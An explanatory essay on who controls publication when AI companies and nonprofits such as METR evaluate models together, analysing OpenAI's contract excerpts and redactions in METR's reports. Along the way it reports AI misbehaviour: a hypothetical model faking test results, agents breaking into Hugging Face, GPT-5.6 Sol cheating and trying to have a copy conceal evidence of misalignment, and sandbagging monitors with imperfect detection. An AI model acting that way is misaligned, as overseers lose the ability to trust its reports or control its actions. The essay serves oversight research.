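# Who decides what gets published when AI companies and nonprofits do research together

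## What the agreements are and why publication terms matter

Companies that develop frontier AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, let some outside research groups test or study systems that the public cannot yet use. Several of these groups are independent nonprofits. To get access, a nonprofit signs a contract in which it promises to keep what it learns secret and often gives the company some say over what it may publish and when. Most of these contracts are secret, so outsiders know only what they can learn from a few published clauses and the parties' public statements, and have to infer the rest.

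METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit with the longest public record of such work. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Some outside testers are businesses, such as Irregular, a security firm that assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.

### What each side brings

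The company has material that outside researchers can't get without its cooperation. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it had given outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and a selection of its own test results. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This access matters because the chain of thought may be the only place to find evidence that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Four companies went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI and how fast progress was going.

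The nonprofit brings test methods, people who know how to use them, and its reputation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, wrote that outside assessments can build confidence in a company's safety claims, add independence of method and supplement expertise. Independence is most of what a nonprofit has to offer, because a rich company can hire its own experts but they would not be independent of it.

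To keep its distance from AI companies, METR relies on donations, takes no funding from the companies, and refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier companies. METR's *Updates* for August 2026 reports around $71 million in new commitments over six months. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their results, though some decline. METR does accept free use of the companies' models. Much of its work depends on access from the companies, and they attach terms to that access.

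### Kinds of joint work

The oldest kind of agreement covers testing before release. The company gives the nonprofit a non-public model (a model, version or snapshot that it has not released to the general public), and the nonprofit runs its own tests. The company then summarises the results in its system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards that is usually published at launch. The nonprofit may also publish its own report, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

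Sometimes outsiders assess a company's tests without running any themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few organisations outside the big companies have the hardware to repeat that, so OpenAI asked for a review of its methods. METR (2025) sent 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Outsiders also review risk reports, in which a company makes its case about the dangers of its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

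Incident investigations are newer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what the agents had done and why (METR, 2026). In a related kind of project, outside researchers spend some weeks inside a company attacking its systems for monitoring its own agents.

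A company may also commission a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the nonprofit Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money, arose from such an arrangement. Other collaborations are looser. For example, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* credits ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, to researchers at UC Berkeley working with OpenAI and other frontier companies. Some papers have authors from both sides, so the company's employees help write text that the company may later review.

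### The devices, from weakest to strongest

The publication terms combine a handful of devices. Taken singly, they rank roughly as follows by the power they give the company.

1. Prepublication review means that the company reads a text before the nonprofit publishes it. This alone gives no power to stop anything. A notice period is the same thing with a clock: the company has a fixed time to comment, and then the text comes out whether the company likes it or not. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the participants a draft one week ahead.
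2. An embargo is an agreed date or event, such as a model launch, before which nothing may appear. It leaves the content alone. It can still cost a good deal, since a warning about a model is most useful before people start using the model.
3. Redaction is the removal or masking of specific information from a text that the nonprofit otherwise publishes. How much this hurts depends on whether the conclusions can stand without the missing facts, which readers have no way to judge. METR therefore sometimes adds a redaction statement, a public note on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions.
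4. An approval right is a contractual power to refuse publication until the company has agreed in writing. It covers the whole text, conclusions included.
5. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which one party promises to keep the other's confidential information secret. If it contains no provision for publishing, the nonprofit has no route to publication at all, short of asking a favour.

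The NDA comes last because an approval right is usually an exception to an NDA. It sets out a procedure for releasing some of the secret material, and a nonprofit with only an NDA would be glad to have it. The order may look odd because nearly every arrangement has an NDA and it sounds like a formality.

The ranking no longer holds when a contract combines devices. If a company may redact any non-public information, and a finding rests entirely on such information, the right to redact amounts to a right to block. A company with an approval right can also gain editorial control, the power to decide a text's conclusions, wording and emphasis, by withholding approval until a paragraph is changed to its liking. The contract can't show whether a company has done this, because that depends on how the company behaved.

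### What companies and readers each need

Companies have a strong case for some control over publication, and METR accepts much of it. In its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR (2026) called it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosure of sensitive intellectual property. Without such a check, a sensible company would share less. METR also acknowledged in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that transparency sometimes trades off against security. In 2026, for example, researchers spent three weeks attacking internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and later three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, and they found new vulnerabilities both times. Publishing the details before the companies had fixed these vulnerabilities would have helped attackers, and possibly the monitored agents.

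Launch plans are also commercially sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) places non-public models in its most restricted category, along with their capabilities, the timing of the evaluations and the developer's identity. Staff refer to these models only by animal codenames.

OpenAI's second reason for approving outside publications is factual accuracy. This reason is harder to accept without reservation. Companies do catch real mistakes, and a nonprofit should want them caught. But the two sides often disagree about whether a sentence about risk is accurate, and a company doesn't need a veto to correct a mistake, because it can send a comment.

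Readers need to know that an unfavourable finding could have been published. Suppose, for illustration, that a test finds serious trouble in 80% of dangerous models and, through false alarms, in 10% of safe ones. If the nonprofit always publishes, a clean report is 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (90% against 20%), which is decent evidence of safety. If the company blocks the bad reports but leaves the text of the others alone, a clean report is just as strong evidence as before. Readers who knew that a test had taken place could also treat a missing report as a bad sign, but they usually don't know, because the NDA can cover the test's existence too.

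Editorial control does a different kind of damage. It makes even honest clean reports less valuable, because outsiders can't tell them from doctored ones. Suppose the company can get half of the bad reports softened until they read like clean ones. Clean reports then appear for 60% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, so a clean report is only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, down from 4.5 times. This is why power over facts should be kept separate from power over conclusions, and why a nonprofit should care about a clause that lets the company change its conclusions, even if it has never had to change one.

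Publication terms matter more when an assessment's conclusion relies on facts that the published text leaves out. In *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. An assessor does it by writing that things look fine on the basis of private facts, and Buck puts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report in this category. The nonprofit can also be the one withholding information, as Buck says the testers are in tests for dangerous capabilities. When the company's facts stay private, readers cannot check the reasoning and must rely on the assessor's reputation and on what the assessor was free to write.

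### The 2023 pilots and the gap that followed

In early 2023 METR, then a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and it published an account that March. Many people came to think of this as an audit, so in 2024 METR posted a correction, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*. METR wrote that nobody should regard it as having audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all done under NDA. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to deploy.

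Access was also limited. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which METR quoted, the testers had several early versions of the model but could not fine-tune it (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI launched. The launched version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements were relevant to the abilities being tested. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would need experiments on the final model, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning.

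So the first well-known case included the strongest device on the list but gave METR no right to publish. METR did publish, presumably with the companies' permission. A reader in March 2023 could not have known whether a worse result would have been published.

In 2024 critics added a more basic complaint, that the companies were hardly using outside evaluators at all. They argued that, judging by the public record, METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023, and other evaluators had little. Google DeepMind had shared a model before release with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, though the critics considered that sharing minimal. It had also let outside groups test a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks. The critics insisted that having a few experts probe a model for ten hours each is much less than having a specialist team run tests that took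 thousands of hours to build, a distinction companies tended to blur. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support from its own staff.

METR's dated list of evaluation reports fits the complaint, with no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the list includes only what METR published and could omit tests done under terms like those of 2023.

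Between August 2024 and September 2026, METR listed fourteen reports and marked eleven of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three concern Chinese models that METR evaluated on its own. A partnership did not always mean early access. GPT-4o, for example, had been public since May 2024 when METR's report on it came out that August. Still, outside evaluation had become fairly routine for OpenAI and Anthropic, and more of its terms became public. METR opened its gpt-oss review in October 2025 with a note that its NDA had required it to submit the post for OpenAI's approval. A month later, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers.

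## Company approval: what the published contract clauses say

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI published three contract excerpts in the appendix to its post on external testing. OpenAI describes them as "illustrative", so any given nonprofit may have signed something different. They evidently come from more than one agreement, since a single contract doesn't usually change its name for a party partway through. In the publication and confidentiality clauses, the outside tester is a "Supplier" that performs services and produces "Work Product". In the third excerpt, a list of exceptions to secrecy, the tester is a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" and the secrets are "Proprietary Information". The excerpts are also inconsistent in places, and whether a nonprofit needs permission to publish at all depends on one of these inconsistencies.

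### The right to publish and its conditions

Under the publication clause, the tester may use its work product for research, academic publication, science or education. Depending on the agreement, the tester "retains" this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right to the tester. OpenAI can license back only what it owns, so under some agreements a nonprofit presumably publishes its own findings under licence from OpenAI.

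The right comes with three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, which is seldom a problem for a nonprofit, though a paid briefing based on the results might break this condition. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information unless OpenAI has expressly agreed in writing beforehand. The tester must also submit the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

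Most importantly, the approval condition is separate from the confidentiality condition. A nonprofit that removes every confidential fact from a paper, leaving only an argument that OpenAI's testing methods are poor, still needs written approval if the argument uses its work product. The word "any" also makes the condition very broad, so it covers a memo to another nonprofit as well as a journal article.

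The excerpts put no limits on how OpenAI uses this power. They set no deadline, so OpenAI can block publication by not responding. They don't list permitted grounds for refusal or require OpenAI to give reasons. They also don't include a promise not to withhold consent unreasonably, which contracts often attach to an approval right. An ellipsis near the start of the publication clause marks a cut, and the full contracts may well contain limits that OpenAI left out. But OpenAI published the excerpts in the name of transparency, and a limit on its own power would have been the obvious thing to include.

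### What counts as confidential

Most of the confidentiality clause covers ordinary matters, such as OpenAI's finances, customers, technology and research, and no nonprofit could reasonably object to that. OpenAI's additions to this list are the problem.

One addition is the output of non-public models, along with any work product that the tester "created or discovered" by using them. If a nonprofit writes 500 prompts and an unreleased model answers them, the answers are OpenAI's confidential information, with the same protection as a customer list. The score the nonprofit calculates from them is also confidential and, on a natural reading, so is its conclusion that the model is dangerous.

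The clause also adds the tester's work product, without specifying which model it came from. Read literally, this covers even tests of a model that anyone can use. The tester must hold all of it "in strict confidence" and may use it only to perform services for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that is public through no fault of the tester, that the tester can show it already had, or that it lawfully got from someone else. These exemptions probably cover a nonprofit's existing test questions, but they don't cover a new finding about an unreleased model, because the nonprofit could hardly have got it anywhere else.

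The agreement's own terms and conditions are confidential as well.

OpenAI's definition of non-public models covers those, "including versions and snapshots thereof", that it has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date. (A snapshot is a saved state of a model during development.) Results that were secret the day before a launch can therefore be published on launch day. But unreleased earlier versions, which nonprofits often test, still count as non-public.

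### Exceptions for time, public versions and the courts

The exceptions are more favorable to the tester. The duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which must be kept secret for as long as they qualify as trade secrets. Roughly, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method easily fits this description. The fact that a model lied to its testers fits less well, though a company could argue that it reveals something about the training.

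There is also an exception for non-commercial research publications. It covers information that OpenAI approved in writing or that results from a version OpenAI has made generally available. Results from a public version therefore need no approval under the exception, which conflicts with the publication clause, where all use of work product needs approval, whichever model it concerns.

The two may be consistent if a test that a nonprofit runs by itself on a public model, outside the contract, is not work product. OpenAI's reply to a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, supports this reading. OpenAI wrote that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model independently, but that results from the pre-release period require approval. However, this is OpenAI's explanation, and the excerpts contain no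 definition of work product that would settle the question.

Information is also exempt if it was developed independently by people without access to the secrets. A large nonprofit could exploit this by keeping some staff off the confidential project and having them test the public model afterwards. A nonprofit with six researchers probably can't spare the staff. The confidentiality clause has no such exemption, so this works only under the other kind of agreement.

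Finally, the tester may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must first make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and to obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, which restricts who may see the material. It must also let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This helps a nonprofit that receives a subpoena, but nothing in the wording permits a nonprofit to warn a regulator on its own initiative.

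### OpenAI's account of its review

OpenAI writes in the post that it reviews and approves publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". The contract excerpts don't limit it to those grounds, and factual accuracy doesn't appear in them. Going by the published wording alone, OpenAI could, without breaching the contract, refuse a text because it was embarrassing. This is consistent with METR's statement that OpenAI could legally have blocked METR's conclusions.

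OpenAI began using its power to approve publications before it gave reasons for it. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call for researchers that closed in January 2025, expresses hope that their insights will contribute to the field but includes no publication terms. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from April, names METR and the evaluator Apollo Research as testers but also includes no terms on what they may publish. In the July survey, OpenAI disclosed the approval requirement without giving a reason. By December, it had given a purpose, "to protect confidential information", in its reply for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). This may just be better drafting. Still, if a purpose appears only in posts and survey replies, OpenAI can revise it without asking the other party.

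OpenAI lists METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's report on o1 and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 as work published after its review. So the approval right is not a blanket ban in practice, although the list covers only approved texts and OpenAI may have refused others. METR named OpenAI's communications and legal team as the approver in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published the same day as the excerpts. Lawyers are a natural choice to check for secrets. Communications staff may simply coordinate outside publications, but their usual job is to look after the company's image.

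System cards work differently because OpenAI publishes them. It told the survey that it prints excerpts the two sides have agreed on or written, and that it has the final say. When it summarizes a nonprofit's findings itself, it shows the nonprofit the summary before publication, and by December 2025 it described this as a check for factual accuracy. Each side can therefore check what the other writes, but only OpenAI can stop publication.

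### A fault in a snapshot that never ships

A made-up case shows how the clauses work together. In March, a nonprofit tests a snapshot of OpenAI's next model on 100 programming tasks. On 30 of them, the model fakes its test results and tells the user that everything passed. The nonprofit reports this to OpenAI, which retrains the model, launches a different version in May and never releases the snapshot.

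Under both kinds of agreement, the nonprofit needs OpenAI's written permission to publish anything about the finding before the launch. The snapshot is a non-public model, and its outputs and the figure of 30 are confidential.

The finding stays confidential after the launch because the definition applies to each version and snapshot separately, so this snapshot is still confidential in June, as it was in March. The nonprofit can run the same tasks on the public model. Suppose it now finds faked results in 3 tasks out of 100. It may publish that result under the exception for public versions, and OpenAI's survey replies also suggest this is allowed, but it may not add that the earlier figure was 30.

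A reader who sees only the 3 learns that the model rarely cheats, but seeing both numbers would prompt the question a safety researcher would want to ask, which is whether retraining removed the habit or taught the model to hide it better. The confidentiality clause also lets a nonprofit that signed it use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. If the nonprofit chose these tasks for the public model because of what it saw in March, a strict lawyer could call even the new test a breach. OpenAI seems unlikely to pursue this, but the nonprofit has to trust that it won't.

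After two years, who decides whether to publish depends on which agreement the nonprofit signed. The publication and confidentiality clauses have no expiry date, so OpenAI still decides under those clauses. Under the list of exceptions, the duty of confidentiality has ended unless the finding is a trade secret. It is also unclear when the two years begin, because they run from "disclosure" and the nonprofit discovered the fault itself. The nonprofit would have to decide for itself, publish, and risk a lawsuit from OpenAI, in which case a court would decide. A nonprofit that depends on OpenAI for its next project has good reason not to take that risk.

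The finding would also be old by then. A nonprofit that tested a version of GPT-4o in August 2024 would have waited until August 2026 to publish, two months after METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fault in an unreleased model can matter to the public because a company can use the model internally long before selling it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI reported that outside safety tests for its latest release finished only after broad internal deployment. OpenAI's reply doesn't show which snapshots of the model staff were using, but a faulty one could plausibly have been among them.

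Small differences between the tested and the launched version are common too. In the same survey, Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. If OpenAI did this, a strict reading of its definition would keep the results for the tested version secret permanently. OpenAI could choose whether to insist on that, though it probably wouldn't over a trivial change.

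### What the other companies have disclosed

Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any contract wording for outside testers. Most of what they have disclosed comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which companies tick boxes to show which publication terms applied to outside tests of their most capable public model, and may add comments. Their answers so far give little information.

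| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pre-release results need approval; OpenAI has the final say on system cards | The same | The same; some findings stay internal |
| Anthropic | No terms disclosed | Testers may publish after review and possible redaction; Anthropic also writes its own summary | The same |
| Google DeepMind | No terms disclosed | Google DeepMind writes a summary and has the final say on it | The same |
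| Meta | No terms disclosed | No reply | Replied, but gave no publication terms |
| xAI | Reported no outside testing before release | Testers may publish after review and possible redaction | No reply |

Anthropic's answer mentions review and redaction but not approval, which leaves unclear whether it can refuse publication. OpenAI ticked the same box, "after company review/possible redaction", but explained in a comment that publishing pre-release results requires its approval, so the box evidently covers arrangements with a veto as well as those without one. Anthropic added no explanation. In 2026 it also named only one outside tester for Claude Opus 4.7, the UK's AI Security Institute, and a government body may well get different terms than a nonprofit would.

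In its replies, Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. It said that it puts high-level summaries in its model cards (its name for system cards) and has the final say on their content. It ticked none of the boxes for terms that let testers publish on their own, which may mean that they aren't allowed to or that none of them asked. Readers can compare a summary with the tester's own report only if the tester publishes one.

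In its 2026 survey response, Meta gave a fairly long list of outside testers, including Apollo Research, Irregular and the biosecurity group SecureBio, but did not answer the question about publication. The Future of Life Institute recorded Meta's publication terms as not specified.

xAI reported no outside testing in July 2025. By December it reported that outsiders had tested Grok 4, in one case for more than five weeks, but did not name them. In 2026 it was one of four companies that did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free use of models, but METR's list of evaluation reports has no entry for an xAI model. This could be because the terms were restrictive, because METR used the access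 for general research, or because it had other priorities.

None of these five companies has ticked the box for the strongest commitment on offer, an advance promise to reproduce an independently written report in the model card without redactions. The Chinese company Zhipu AI ticked it in July 2025, along with three others. The company, now called Z.ai, said in the December survey that testers could publish without its approval. Its tester was an institute under a Chinese ministry. In 2026 it reported that it had commissioned no independent tests before release, so the right to publish had little practical value.

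The closest that Google, Meta and xAI come to public terms is in the rules of their bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws in products. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google lets the researcher decide when to disclose a flaw but expects advance notice, Meta wants reasonable time to investigate first, and xAI requires secrecy until it has closed the report. These rules mostly concern security flaws in products that are already public, and xAI excludes the behaviour of its models altogether. They don't carry over to a nonprofit reading confidential material. Google's rule does show that a large company can accept a notice period when it has shared no confidential material.

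### Why the terms stay unknown

Outsiders know so little partly because OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". A nonprofit that has signed this needs OpenAI's consent to publish the clause that binds it, or even to summarize it in a sentence such as "OpenAI may refuse publication for any reason". METR discloses at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI required review and approval, and that disclosure also needed OpenAI's approval.

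The November excerpts loosened this restriction somewhat, because public information is exempt and any nonprofit may now quote them. But a nonprofit that confirmed which version it had signed, or complained that its own contract was worse, would be disclosing a term of its agreement. OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and the people best placed to correct any wrong impression they give need its permission to do so.

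Secrecy also weakens nonprofits when they negotiate. OpenAI knows what it has conceded to every tester, while each tester knows only its own contract. If one nonprofit obtained a 30-day limit on OpenAI's review, the next would have no way of learning that OpenAI had agreed to it. Whether Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI use similar clauses is unknown. If they do, the lack of complaints from nonprofits about their terms is not evidence that the terms are good.

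Companies often keep contracts secret for mundane reasons, such as hiding a discount from other customers. That reason hardly applies to METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations. Partial openness also seems workable. Anthropic makes participants in its bug bounty sign an NDA but lets them disclose that the programme exists and that they are in it. OpenAI could go further and let nonprofits publish the contract clauses that govern what they can publish, without revealing anything about its models.

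## What approval has changed in METR's evaluation reports

The contract excerpts show what OpenAI is allowed to do to a nonprofit's text, but the best public evidence of what it has done is METR's reports on OpenAI's models. METR submitted four of these reports to OpenAI for approval between August 2025 and June 2026, and disclosed this in a "note on independence" in each. METR or its staff have also disclosed what they removed from two of the four.

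### Approval came with deeper access

METR's reports before GPT-5 needed no approval from OpenAI. The GPT-5 evaluation of August 2025 relied more on private information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two advances. One was an AI monitor that read GPT-5's reasoning. It caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The other was a new "assurance checklist", a series of questions about the model and the company. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

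METR explained in later notes that OpenAI had to approve the post because this kind of access involved sharing sensitive information. In June 2025, METR tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement. It could publish without anyone's permission, but it had no developer to ask about how the models were trained.

The terms stayed much the same for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that METR tested over two weeks in November 2025. METR received an early version on 4 November. The next day, it received a version with readable reasoning and sent OpenAI its checklist. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the model and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November, so OpenAI's review took at most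 five days.

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and access to raw chains of thought. METR also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire from its *Frontier Risk Report*. In that pilot, METR let companies approve the release of non-public evidence but gave them no editorial control.

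The gpt-oss review, published in October 2025, was different because METR was checking OpenAI's methods. OpenAI gave METR and other reviewers an early draft of its paper on the experiments, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI had trained in the same way. The reviewers could then question OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI would only consider recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities, and were feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version of its guidelines for recommendations had also covered safeguards.

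### The cuts in the GPT-5 report

Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the GPT-5 redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed:

- additional details and specific language about the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some additional context around an interim report that METR shared with OpenAI on 1 August

Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as robust formal oversight.

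The checklist cut is probably the most important of the three, because the value of an assurance depends on its exact wording. In the later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR summarized OpenAI as stating that there had been no "direct" training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence that would "directly contradict" METR's core results. A careful reader would want to know what OpenAI counted as direct. METR had more detail than it published and considered its summary accurate, but it had not verified OpenAI's statements and assumed for the assessment that they were true.

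Longer reasoning extracts would let readers check METR's judgment. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR used a monitor to look for signs of deliberate underperformance in 51 runs. It flagged seven, and METR's staff read those and decided that all seven were false alarms. They may well have been right, but outsiders would need the full reasoning to form their own view, and METR printed only short excerpts. (The monitor had also missed about a fifth of the artificial examples in an earlier test.)

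The missing context about the interim report is harder to assess. METR published its final report on 7 August, six days after sharing the interim one. The context might have shown what OpenAI learned from METR in the week before publication, or it might have been routine correspondence.

### The missing comparison in the gpt-oss review

The most troubling documented cut is the one "material edit" that METR disclosed in the gpt-oss review. It concerned METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's policy on severe risks (the Preparedness Framework).

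METR asked because it was unclear whether OpenAI would classify a later model as High if it beat the expert baselines on all four biology tests. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten them on every test except ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. Without a criterion stated in advance, a company can look at the results first and then decide how much they matter.

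OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" that included test results, threat models, safeguards and other factors. METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Both answers could be true if the thresholds are one input to the holistic process, but the second gives the impression that OpenAI had committed itself much more firmly in advance.

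METR's draft also mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and the earlier version METR had seen. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because the company treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential, and METR did so.

Readers therefore lost evidence of how OpenAI handled the request. OpenAI may have deleted a criterion that was in the early draft, which would be serious, or it may only have reworded a vague passage. METR knows which, and it considered the comparison relevant enough to include in its discussion of OpenAI's response. For four of its six urgent recommendations, METR points to material in the published paper that anyone can look up. The request for criteria is the only urgent recommendation that METR didn't count as implemented, and also the one where METR had to remove part of the evidence.

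OpenAI also reported nine adopted recommendations, while METR's own tally adds up to eight. METR called the request for criteria "partially addressed" and did not count it as implemented, so OpenAI may have counted it as the ninth. If so, the two sides disagreed about the recommendation on which readers lost evidence.

OpenAI had a reasonable motive for the cut. People share rough drafts more freely when they know that reviewers won't quote them, and academic journals expect similar discretion from their referees. OpenAI also let METR disclose the edit and the reason for it. If OpenAI had wanted to suppress criticism, it would have first cut METR's objection to its keeping the thresholds private, which is still in the published review.

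OpenAI removed critical evidence citing only confidentiality, which it could do whether or not it objected to METR's conclusion. A promise to review only for confidentiality gives weak protection when the company's own changes of mind count as confidential.

### No itemized cuts since then

METR doesn't appear to have listed any specific cuts for the reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its notes on both, it writes that it made no changes to "conclusions, takeaways or tone (or any other changes we considered problematic)" because of OpenAI's review. This wording doesn't rule out changes that METR considered harmless.

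Both reports omit some private information that supports their arguments. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and projected how high the time horizon of OpenAI's models might rise within six months. Its worst case for April 2026 was 13 hours and 25 minutes, and it used 20 hours as a conservative upper bound.

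The projection depends on how long OpenAI had similarly capable models before releasing this one, because a longer lead means more progress by April. METR assumed 60 days, a figure it chose before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. Confidential information from OpenAI later made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit. The entry for this in the table of assurances reads only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions, so readers can question the 60-day figure but can't see what reassured METR.

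Private information may have mattered even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR's own measurement largely failed. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with a very wide margin of error if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The last figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR considered none of the three robust.

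METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI could have blocked this main conclusion to the extent that it relied on scores that were not public.

### An informal understanding against a legal right

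In nearly identical footnotes in both reports, METR accepts that companies may check outside reports for accidental leaks. It says it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the review was such a check and not an approval of conclusions about safety or risk. METR adds that it can freely publish anything that depends only on access or information that is now public.

METR says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it warns readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight that the public can rely on METR to provide. It still considers the evaluations an excellent step forward, because they let both sides try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

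METR's position is candid and mostly persuasive. It could have described only the reassuring understanding with OpenAI and left out the company's legal right, and few readers would have noticed. The weakness is that METR has pointed to nothing binding that would hold OpenAI to the understanding. OpenAI might honor it for years, but a new manager or a nervous lawyer could still invoke the contract at a critical moment.

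The two sides may not have understood the review in the same way. OpenAI lists factual accuracy among the purposes of its review, whereas METR mentions only confidentiality and intellectual property in its footnote. If OpenAI thought a sentence such as "this model poses little risk" was wrong, it would have grounds to object under its own description of the review but not under METR's.

The evidence so far favors METR's account, because OpenAI has approved embarrassing statements about itself and its model. It approved a report stating that GPT-5.6 Sol had a record cheating rate and that, in incidents OpenAI had disclosed to METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also approved the criticism of its secret thresholds.

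None of these cases, however, tested the understanding very much. METR concluded that catastrophic risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was low, and it took the fairly open misbehavior of GPT-5.6 Sol as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could catch something worse. A harder test would be a report, based on OpenAI's private data, that found a model too dangerous to launch. OpenAI might approve that as well, but its approval of reports that find a model tolerably safe is weak evidence that it would.

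METR also called the November evaluation a pilot. By June it had dropped that word from the footnote but kept the terms nearly unchanged. Informality is easier to justify while everyone is experimenting than once the practice becomes routine.

### What readers can check for themselves

Readers can compare METR's review of gpt-oss with OpenAI's published paper and run their own tests on models that are now public. They can also check METR's arithmetic and dispute its assumptions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published the results of several alternative analyses, including one that left out seven faulty tasks and raised the estimate from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 28 minutes.

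METR says it changed no conclusion after review, but it says so in texts that OpenAI approved, and outsiders can't check the drafts. The statement is still some evidence, because if OpenAI had forced a change, METR could have left the statement out or refused to publish. Including it anyway would have meant lying to readers whose trust is METR's main asset. The statement covers only changes made because of the review, not anything METR left out of its drafts because it expected OpenAI to object. There is no evidence that METR did this, but the notes wouldn't show it if it had.

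Readers have to trust that OpenAI's private answers were truthful and that METR summarized them fairly. METR vouches only for its summary.

How much this matters depends on how settled the methods are. A buyer doesn't need to see an electrician's notes, because electricians follow known standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on loss-of-control risk has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. If that is right, competent evaluators could disagree about the same evidence, so readers need METR's evidence as well as its verdict, and cuts can do harm even if they leave every conclusion intact.

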